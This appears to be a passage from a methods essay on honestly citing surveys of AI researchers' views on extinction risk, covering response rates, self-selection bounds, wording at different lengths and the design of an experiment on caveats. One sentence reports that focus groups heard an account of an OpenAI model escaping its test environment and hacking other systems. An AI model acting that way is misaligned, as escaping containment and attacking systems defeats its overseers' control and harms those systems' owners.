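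When nothing limits the ratio, the writer shouldn't calculate a range. People who choose to attend a talk on extinction could differ from the public by a ratio of 6 or 20, and readers would learn almost nothing from a range wide enough to include those values.

### One figure at four lengths

The answers on long-run outcomes are the best ESPAI result to quote briefly, because AI Impacts put that question to everyone. It also produced the lowest of the four shares, so nobody can accuse the writer of picking the most alarming one. A headline has room for the limit to respondents and the date, but not for the response rate:

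> Over a third of AI researchers in 2023 survey saw at least 10% risk of catastrophe

"Over a third" replaces 38% because two percentages in one line are easy to confuse. "Catastrophe" is vaguer than "extinction" but more accurate, since the answer option gave extinction only as an example. "In 2023 survey" limits the claim less than "who answered" does, so the first paragraph under the headline should include "who answered".

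A speaker can't refer listeners to a footnote, and few of them will retain more than two or three numbers. The response rate can still fit into one sentence:

> About one in seven of the AI researchers invited to take a 2023 survey responded, and more than a third of those respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of something as bad as human extinction.

This leaves out the direction of possible bias. A speaker with time for a second sentence should add "The worried ones may have been keener to answer", which most listeners will understand without an explanation of selection ratios.

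A news paragraph has room for all six steps:

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked them to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and 38% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The response rate was 15%. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, although the invitation didn't mention risk. If they were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, the true share would be about 23%, still a substantial minority.

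The paragraph also includes the assumption built into the question. The two shorter versions omit it, which is a loss because Thomas Dietterich objected to that assumption, among other things, when he criticized the survey.

In a policy footnote, the aim is to let a sceptical official check everything:

> The October 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, reported by Grace and colleagues (2025), reached 18,459 researchers who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in JMLR. Of these, 2,778 (15.0%) answered at least one question. One question asked respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist at some point. Of the 2,704 who answered it, 37.8% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome described as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment,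 the corresponding shares were 41%, 47% and 51%. If researchers who gave at least 10% were twice as likely to respond as others, the 37.8% would fall to 23% among all those invited; if they were two-thirds as likely, it would rise to 48%. These ratios are assumptions, and the resulting range doesn't include a sampling error of about two points. Respondents were offered $50, and the survey was funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

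Naming the funders will lose some trust among readers who already distrust effective altruism, but AAPOR requires the researchers who ran the survey to name them, and a critic will do so anyway. The footnote also gives the three higher shares, so an official who has seen "51%" elsewhere can tell where it came from.

### The same rules for a reassuring figure

People who think the alarm is exaggerated also have a survey they like to cite. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by the UCL team, reports that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote an article for the public titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers, "Our survey suggests not". Neither the article nor the paper's abstract mentions a response rate or self-selection. The abstract also refers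 to "AI researchers", whereas ESPAI's abstract refers to "respondents".

The UCL team sampled from authors of AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, including people who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. In June and July 2024, it invited 99,516 of them at random and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 completed it. The team analyzed the 4,260 completed surveys that had recorded consent. The open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received 3,718 answers.

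Three response rates are possible from these counts. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. They cite AAPOR's "Response Rate 6", which includes partial interviews and can give a high figure. For the five-country expert survey described in *Sample characteristics*, it gives 31.8%, while counting only complete interviews would give about 15%. AI Impacts puts the UCL rate at 4%, which matches the answers kept for analysis, and compares it with ESPAI's 15%, which counts anyone who answered at least one question. Measured the same way, the rates for UCL and ESPAI are about 5% and 14% for completed surveys, and about 8% and 18% for surveys started. ESPAI did better on both measures, but by less than AI Impacts' comparison suggests.

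Self-selection does little to weaken the UCL result, in which exactly 3.4% of respondents named existential risk. Using the same ratios as before, if researchers with that concern were between two-thirds and twice as likely to respond as others, the true share would be between 2% and 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that some self-selection is likely, but even a large amount wouldn't make existential risk most researchers' main worry.

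The wording of the question and the coding of the answers matter more. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. "Existential risk" came sixteenth, and "alignment and control", with 4.0%, was a separate category. If no answer fell into both, together they would make up 7.4% and come fourth, just ahead of jobs. But it would be unfair to combine only these two categories, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The finding that researchers worry more about how people use AI therefore looks solid, while "not in the top ten" depends partly on how the coders divided the categories. Karanam does mention that a larger group worried about control or alignment.

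The question asked only for the main worry, but Karanam's title turns "few name it first" into "researchers aren't concerned", which is a bigger error than leaving out the response rate. AAPOR's guide for journalists recommends comparing a poll with others on the same topic while allowing for differences in wording, and ESPAI is an obvious comparison here. A version that follows the six steps would be:

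> In a 2024 survey of researchers who had published AI papers, 3% of those who answered an open question named existential risk as their biggest worry, and 4% named alignment or control. About 5% of those invited completed the survey. If people who would name existential risk were between two-thirds as likely and twice as likely to respond as others, the true share would be between 2% and 5%. Few researchers seem to put extinction first, but the question didn't measure how many think it possible.

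### Where to put the response rate

In the preprint on the 2023 ESPAI, the response rate first appears around page 20, in a discussion of limitations. On the forum, the commenter lilly raised this as a minor complaint, saying that papers in lilly's own area normally give the rate up front, if not in the abstract. In the journal version, the rate appears on page 16 of 48. By then, Grace and colleagues had added two sentences to the abstract, saying that they had taken significant steps to minimise and evaluate bias and that most groups responded at similar rates. They could easily have fitted in "Response rate 15%" too. Without it, someone who reads only the abstract learns that the checks went well but not that 85% of those reached didn't answer. The claim about similar rates is also rather generous, since women, researchers in industry and highly cited authors each responded at roughly two-thirds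 of the base rate.

AAPOR has long accepted that a short report can refer readers to a fuller one for its methods. Under its 2026 code, researchers should also make a reasonable effort to spare readers from navigating "multiple sources or links". AAPOR explained in a marginal note on the draft it sent to members that this sentence is a reminder to make disclosures easy to find. By that standard, a response rate on page 16 is disclosed but poorly placed, and a campaign that only links to the paper in its leaflet has hardly disclosed the rate.

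The response rate should go in the same paragraph as the figure, with the detailed counts in a note. A footnote would keep the main text readable, and readers who care about methods know to look there, but journalists and other campaigners copy sentences without their footnotes. It is less clear whether the rate should come before or after the figure. In the Ohio telephone experiments, graduates scrutinised a poll's quality most when they heard an unwelcome result first and the methods afterwards, so giving the rate first might make sceptics judge the poll more evenly. However, the evidence is thin, and a sentence that opens with a response rate is dull. This is hardly a problem in speech, where the rate can go in the middle of the sentence.

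### Citing a survey one distrusts

The forum discussion also considered whether to cite such surveys at all, which better wording can't settle. lilly, who had cited their results before, could see that doing so might be rhetorically useful, because readers seldom check references closely, but thought people shouldn't make a habit of it. Christiano replied that it is dishonest to cite work that you think provides no evidence, and more so if you expect readers not to check. He thought the 15% rate did little harm to the survey's main conclusions, but said that someone who believed non-response made the survey uninformative definitely shouldn't cite it.

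Christiano's principle seems right. A writer who cites a survey in support of a claim implies that it gives some reason to believe the claim, and a caveat doesn't remove that implication. A writer who thinks the number is worthless but writes "38% of respondents saw a serious risk, though the sample may be unrepresentative" is still deliberately leaving readers with a number near 38%.

But few people hold such an extreme view. lilly was "not inclined to update very much", which is different from not updating at all. Someone in that position can honestly cite ESPAI for a weaker claim, such as that worry about extinction isn't confined to a handful of researchers. Anyone can also honestly cite a survey they distrust to criticise it or to explain where a popular belief came from, as long as they make that purpose clear.

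Writers can test themselves by asking whether they would trust the same survey if its results had been the opposite. Someone who relies on ESPAI but rejects the UCL survey purely because few people completed it is being inconsistent, since about 86% of the people contacted for ESPAI didn't complete it either. Relying on the UCL survey and rejecting ESPAI for that reason is just as inconsistent. Preferring one survey requires a different reason, such as which question bears on the claim or what each team did to reduce bias.

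### Common faults

| Fault | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vague hedge | "The sample may not be fully representative", with no rate, cause or direction | Say how many answered and who may be over-represented |
| Wrong denominator | A response rate of 7% or less for a single ESPAI question | Leave out people who were never shown the question |
| "Experts believe" | The sentence is about the whole field, in the present tense | "Respondents said", with the year |
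| Caveat used as refutation | "Only 15% answered, so researchers aren't worried" | "So the views of the other 85% are uncertain" |
| Caveat lost in retelling | The percentage survives but "who answered" doesn't | Put the limit in the same clause as the figure, and ask for a correction |

A vague hedge doesn't help readers tell a good survey from a poor one, because the same words would fit a survey with a 90% response rate. Writers are tempted to use one because it feels honest and commits them to nothing. It might satisfy AAPOR's requirement for a general statement of limitations, but readers of a message about extinction need to know the survey's particular limitation.

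Critics and advocates both use caveats as refutations. A critic may treat ESPAI's 15,700 non-respondents as people who aren't worried, and an advocate may dismiss the UCL result because about 95% of those invited didn't complete the survey. The advocate's mistake is easier to show with arithmetic. If existential risk were the main worry of half the UCL sampling frame, people with that worry must have been about 28 times less likely to respond than everyone else.

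Losing the caveat in retelling is the hardest fault to prevent, because the person who drops it usually didn't write the original. AAPOR expects researchers to publicly correct distortions of their data, including those by partners and sponsors, in a forum as similar as possible to the one where the results appeared. A campaign could adopt the same rule for its own claims. If a speaker tells a conference that "half of AI researchers" expect a serious risk of extinction, a correction on a methods page won't reach the audience, but a message to everyone who attended might. Before publishing, the writer can also ask a colleague to shorten the message to one line, to see whether "who answered" is too easy to remove.

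## Testing whether a caveat weakens a message about AI risk

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether a response rate or a warning about self-selection changes how readers react to a message about AI researchers' alarm. Predictions about the effect of such caveats come from studies of unemployment figures, COVID-19 and opinion polls. Several teams have tested other messages about AI risk, and their results suggest how to design a direct test.

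### The nearest experiments

The closest test is an informal poll that Katja Grace and Nathan Young describe in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* They asked about 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates, behind even a control argument that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

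The figures in the argument may explain this. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) summarises it as saying that the median member of various expert groups often gives a probability of, for example, 0.4% to 5%. The median estimate among participants was 11%, and in a 2023 poll of US adults by the research group Rethink Priorities it was 15%. One commenter on the results pointed out that people who start above 5% have reason to lower their estimate when they learn that experts say 5%. Chance could also explain the result, because the main round had only about 45 people per argument. But if an expert figure can reassure readers, a caveat that makes them discount the figure could leave them more worried.

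The first round of the poll also included something like a caveat. Each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The counterargument to expert opinion was that most of these experts have no demonstrated skill at forecasting. Like a response-rate caveat, this is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. However, the first round was small, and Grace and Young compared successive rounds instead of assigning people to them at random.

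Larger experiments have tested alarming messages without varying the reported share of researchers who are alarmed. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Reading five headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

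Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 Americans into four groups. Three were told that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth was given no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts, taken together, raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. The university's news article, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because it seemed more credible. If so, a more modest claim can sometimes be more persuasive, but with about 610 people per group, the differences between dates could be due to chance.

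*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. A pessimistic political statement about AI and jobs raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. A balanced statement, which called the future uncertain and described benefits as well as harms, raised it by 4.0 points. Admitting uncertainty therefore didn't cancel the effect, but the two statements differed in too many ways to show what a caveat alone would do.

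Campaign research suggests that support for regulation may not depend on expert alarm. In a message test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. Warnings from the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, which participants found much more persuasive. Focus groups can't measure the size of such an effect, and these participants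 heard warnings from three executives rather than the results of a survey of researchers.

#### Messages about scientific consensus

Experiments on consensus messages are more comparable to citing a headline survey percentage, because these messages tell people what proportion of scientists agree. On climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, a single message typically raises people's estimate of scientific agreement by about half a standard deviation, but their own beliefs by only about an eighth of one. For AI, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which consensus messages raised support for AI research indirectly, by making people think that more scientists agreed. However, those messages concerned AI's benefits, and a minority of researchers who see a 10% chance of catastrophe is not a consensus.

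These messages can also change what readers think of the scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with 2,545 Americans, examined how consensus information affects belief in climate change by changing how credible people find climate scientists. Readers may start with a lower opinion of AI researchers than of climate scientists. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys from 2023 to 2025 that attribute the difference mainly to a fear that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences. Someone who distrusts AI researchers for that reason might still believe them when they say their work is dangerous.

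### Designing the missing experiment

Every participant would read the same sentence: "In a 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction." Like most messages, it omits "who answered" after "AI researchers", because adding those words to only some versions would change two things at once. The experimenters would then randomly choose what each participant reads next.

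| Group | Text after the figure |
|---|---|
| Figure alone | "The results appeared in January 2024." |
| Response rate | "The response rate was 15%." |
| Response rate with a comparison | "The response rate was 15%. Surveys sent to this many people usually get about 10%." |
| Self-selection warning | "Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond." |
| Range | "If worried researchers were between two-thirds as likely and twice as likely as others to respond, the true share would be between 23% and 48%." |
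| Caveat answered | "Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but the invitation didn't mention risk. If they were twice as likely to respond, the true share would still be about 23%." |

The first group's message includes the publication date so that it isn't noticeably shorter than the others. The last version repeats the self-selection warning and adds an answer, so comparing it with the version that leaves the warning unanswered shows the answer's effect. Comparing the second and third versions shows the effect of including the typical response rate.

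The experimenters would have to choose that typical rate before seeing any results. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a survey that offered AI conference authors a $50 gift card, and 120 of the 8,000 people contacted (1.5%) took part. A rate of 15% looks high next to that, but the 10% in the table is a fairer choice because it comes from an analysis of many surveys.

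A seventh group should read an unrelated text with no figure. Without this group, the experimenters couldn't tell whether the 38% figure raises concern at all, and the AI Impacts poll gives reason to doubt that it does. A few hundred more people could read something much more frightening, to check that the questionnaire can detect a change in concern. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a "Doomsday" group for this purpose.

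#### The later criticism

Everyone would answer the questions once. Then a random half of each group would read a critic's comment: "In that survey, 85% of the invited researchers never answered, so the 38% is weak evidence about the field." The other half would read a comment on something else, and everyone would answer the questions again. The critic's comment should leave out funding and the vagueness of the scenarios, which critics raised in Scientific American, because a caveat about response rates doesn't prepare readers for those criticisms.

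The critic also should not accuse the writer of hiding the response rate, since that would be false for the groups that had read it. But real critics can accuse a writer who left the rate out of hiding it, so the experiment may underestimate how much disclosure protects the writer. People who have just rated their trust may also stick to their first answer when asked again. To check for this, the experimenters could let a random quarter of participants skip the first round of questions.

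### What to measure

The first outcome measure is participants' estimate of how many of every 100 AI researchers would give at least a 10% chance of such an outcome. Some will type 38 just because they remember it. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* examines this problem in climate research. It finds that people who repeated the 97% from the message also reported being more persuaded by it, so a repeated number can reflect real belief. It is still worth asking participants separately what the survey found and what they think is true of all AI researchers.

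To measure trust in the number, the experimenters could copy van der Bles and colleagues, who averaged ratings of how reliable and how trustworthy a figure seemed. To measure trust in the source, they would need separate questions about the survey's organisers and the writer of the message. A further question about AI researchers would show whether readers who doubt the survey also think less of the researchers.

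The test should measure concern with at least two questions, one on how worried participants are and one on how likely they think catastrophe is. Everyone should answer in the same format, because people in the AI Impacts poll gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from ranges. Asking how convincing the message was can't replace these questions, since one participant in that poll rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their probability from 26% to zero.

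Questions about policy support should cover specific measures as well as regulation in general, because conservatives in Engagious' focus groups accepted particular rules more readily than "more regulation". Signing a petition is a more demanding test than stating an opinion. Almost 43% of participants in the study by Battiston and colleagues said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. At that rate, an experiment testing a caveat would need about 7,100 people per group to detect a drop of a quarter, to 2.25%.

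### How many participants

The required sample depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, *d*, measured in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size between two equal groups, using the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

> *n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. In the first British experiment, giving a range reduced trust in the number by 0.17, and detecting an effect of that size requires about 540 people per group. Because halving the effect quadruples the required sample, an effect of 0.10 requires 1,570 people per group and an effect of 0.05 requires 6,280.

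With 1,570 people in each of the seven groups, the experiment would need 10,990 participants, about as many as Battiston and colleagues or Hoes and Gilardi recruited. But only 785 people in each group would read the criticism, and among them the smallest reliably detectable difference between two versions of the message is 0.14. For testing whether criticism weakens one version more than another, the smallest detectable effect rises to 0.20, because the test compares two differences. If a quarter of participants were well-educated sceptics, who earlier poll experiments suggest would react most, the experiment could detect only effects of about 0.20 or larger among them.

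Concern will probably be the hardest outcome to study. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's mean estimate of the risk rose by only six percentage points after an hour-long event at Harvard, and there was no control group to show how much of that rise the event caused. One sentence about a survey will presumably have a smaller effect. If the figure raised concern by 0.10 standard deviations and the caveat removed a quarter of that, detecting the difference of 0.025 would take about 25,000 people per group.

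Comparing five caveats with the figure alone on five outcomes requires 25 tests. Even if no caveat had any effect, about one test would probably come out significant by chance. The experimenters should name their main comparison in advance, for example the effect of the response rate on trust in the number. If they want to treat all five caveats equally on that outcome, they can require significance at the 1% level, which raises the sample for an effect of 0.10 to about 2,340 per group. One of Hoes and Gilardi's results had a *p*-value of 0.04, which rose to 0.25 after they adjusted for the number of tests.

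### Why "not significant" doesn't mean harmless

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a harmful one. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a trial with Dutch psychiatrists, disclosing who had paid for a study made no significant difference to its credibility, but the researchers warned against concluding that disclosure and credibility were unrelated.

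In the first British experiment on ranges, the 95% confidence interval for the change in trust in the number ran from a loss of 0.43 points to a gain of 0.01. The interval included zero, so the result was not significant, but a loss of 0.43 points was almost as compatible with the data as no loss.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the caveat does matter, and is used to check whether the data rule this out. The experimenters choose a margin, the largest effect they would consider unimportant. Suppose it is 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.13 points on the British seven-point scale. They run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss of 0.10 or more and the other to rule out a gain that large. If each uses the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and +0.10.

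With 1,570 people per group, that interval extends about 0.06 either side of the observed effect. If the caveat appeared to lower trust by 0.03, the interval would run from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.03, and the experimenters could call the effect negligible by their own standard. If it appeared to lower trust by 0.06, the ordinary test would not be significant, but the interval would include losses of up to 0.12, so they could not conclude either that the caveat lowers trust or that its effect is negligible.

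An equivalence test can require a larger sample than an ordinary one. If the true effect is zero, 1,570 people per group is slightly too few, since an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,710. If the caveat weakens the message by 0.05, which is still within the margin, the number rises to about 4,900. A wider margin makes the test easier to pass, so experimenters should set and justify the margin before collecting data. A margin of 0.25 would let them call a caveat harmless even if it weakened the message nearly as much as labelling evidence "low quality" did in the eye-protection experiment.

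A test can sensibly aim to show that trust in the source is equivalent with and without the caveat, and a campaigner may sensibly aim to show the same for concern about AI risk. Equivalence is the wrong aim for readers' estimates of the share of experts who are alarmed, because a caveat that didn't change those estimates would have failed to inform anyone.

### Reading the results

Supporters of disclosure should hope that the caveat lowers readers' estimates of the share of researchers who are worried and their trust in the number, while an equivalence test confirms that their trust in the source hardly changed. Readers would then have limited the claim without thinking worse of the people who made it. An average estimate of 30% would be within the range that plausible self-selection allows, but 10% would mean that readers had overreacted. The experimenters should also count how many people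 answer exactly 15%, the response rate, since some may mistake it for the share of researchers who are worried.

Even if a caveat also lowers trust in the source, disclosure may still be worthwhile when readers are likely to hear the criticism later. To find out, the experimenters should compare final levels of trust, not how far trust fell after the criticism, because disclosure protects trust only if readers who saw the caveat end up trusting the source more than those who didn't. Suppose trust drops from 4.5 to 3.9 among readers who saw the figure alone, and from 4.2 to 3.9 among those who saw a caveat. The criticism lowered trust half as much in the second group, but both groups ended at the same level because the caveat had already lowered trust by 0.3.

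If a caveat makes readers trust the number more, they may be believing the survey because the writer was candid. Higher trust could be justified only in the third group compared with the second, because the third also sees a typical response rate.

The estimated share might fall without any change in concern. In that case, readers may be worried for reasons unrelated to the survey, and the group that saw no figure would help to show this. If that group is as concerned as everyone else, neither the figure nor the caveat affected concern. If people who saw the figure alone are less concerned than those who saw no figure, the figure reassured them, and a caveat may partly undo that. If concern falls but policy support doesn't, that would fit Engagious' finding that people supported safety rules without fearing catastrophe.

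If adding the caveat doesn't change participants' responses, experimenters should first check whether participants noticed it. A null result among people who can't say how many researchers responded, even when asked immediately afterwards, doesn't show that disclosure is harmless. But experimenters shouldn't drop these people from the main analysis. People who remember a caveat may differ from those who don't, so comparing only those who remember it would undo the random assignment.

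### Repetition and retelling

In a survey experiment, paid participants read a message once and answer questions within minutes. Campaign audiences may see the same figure twenty times, only twice with the caveat, and forget where they read either. They could forget the caveat sooner than the number, or repetition could make the number familiar and therefore less alarming. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* tested media items on 500 people but didn't measure how long the effects lasted. A summary of the paper says that about half of such effects persisted in earlier research.

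The experimenters could question participants again a month later, but some won't reply, and those who do may be the ones most interested in AI. The follow-up would then have its own non-response problem. If the caveat affects who replies, the groups may no longer be comparable, even though they were randomly assigned.

Testing whether the caveat survives retelling needs a different design. Each participant could summarise the message in one sentence for a friend, and new participants could read those summaries and write their own. After three or four rounds, the experimenters would count how often the summaries still included the 38% figure, and how often those also included the 15% response rate. They could also test whether "of those who answered", in the same clause as the figure, lasts for more rounds than a separate sentence about the response rate. This design would still leave out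 journalists and campaigners, who choose what to repeat and may have reasons to drop the caveat that paid participants don't have.
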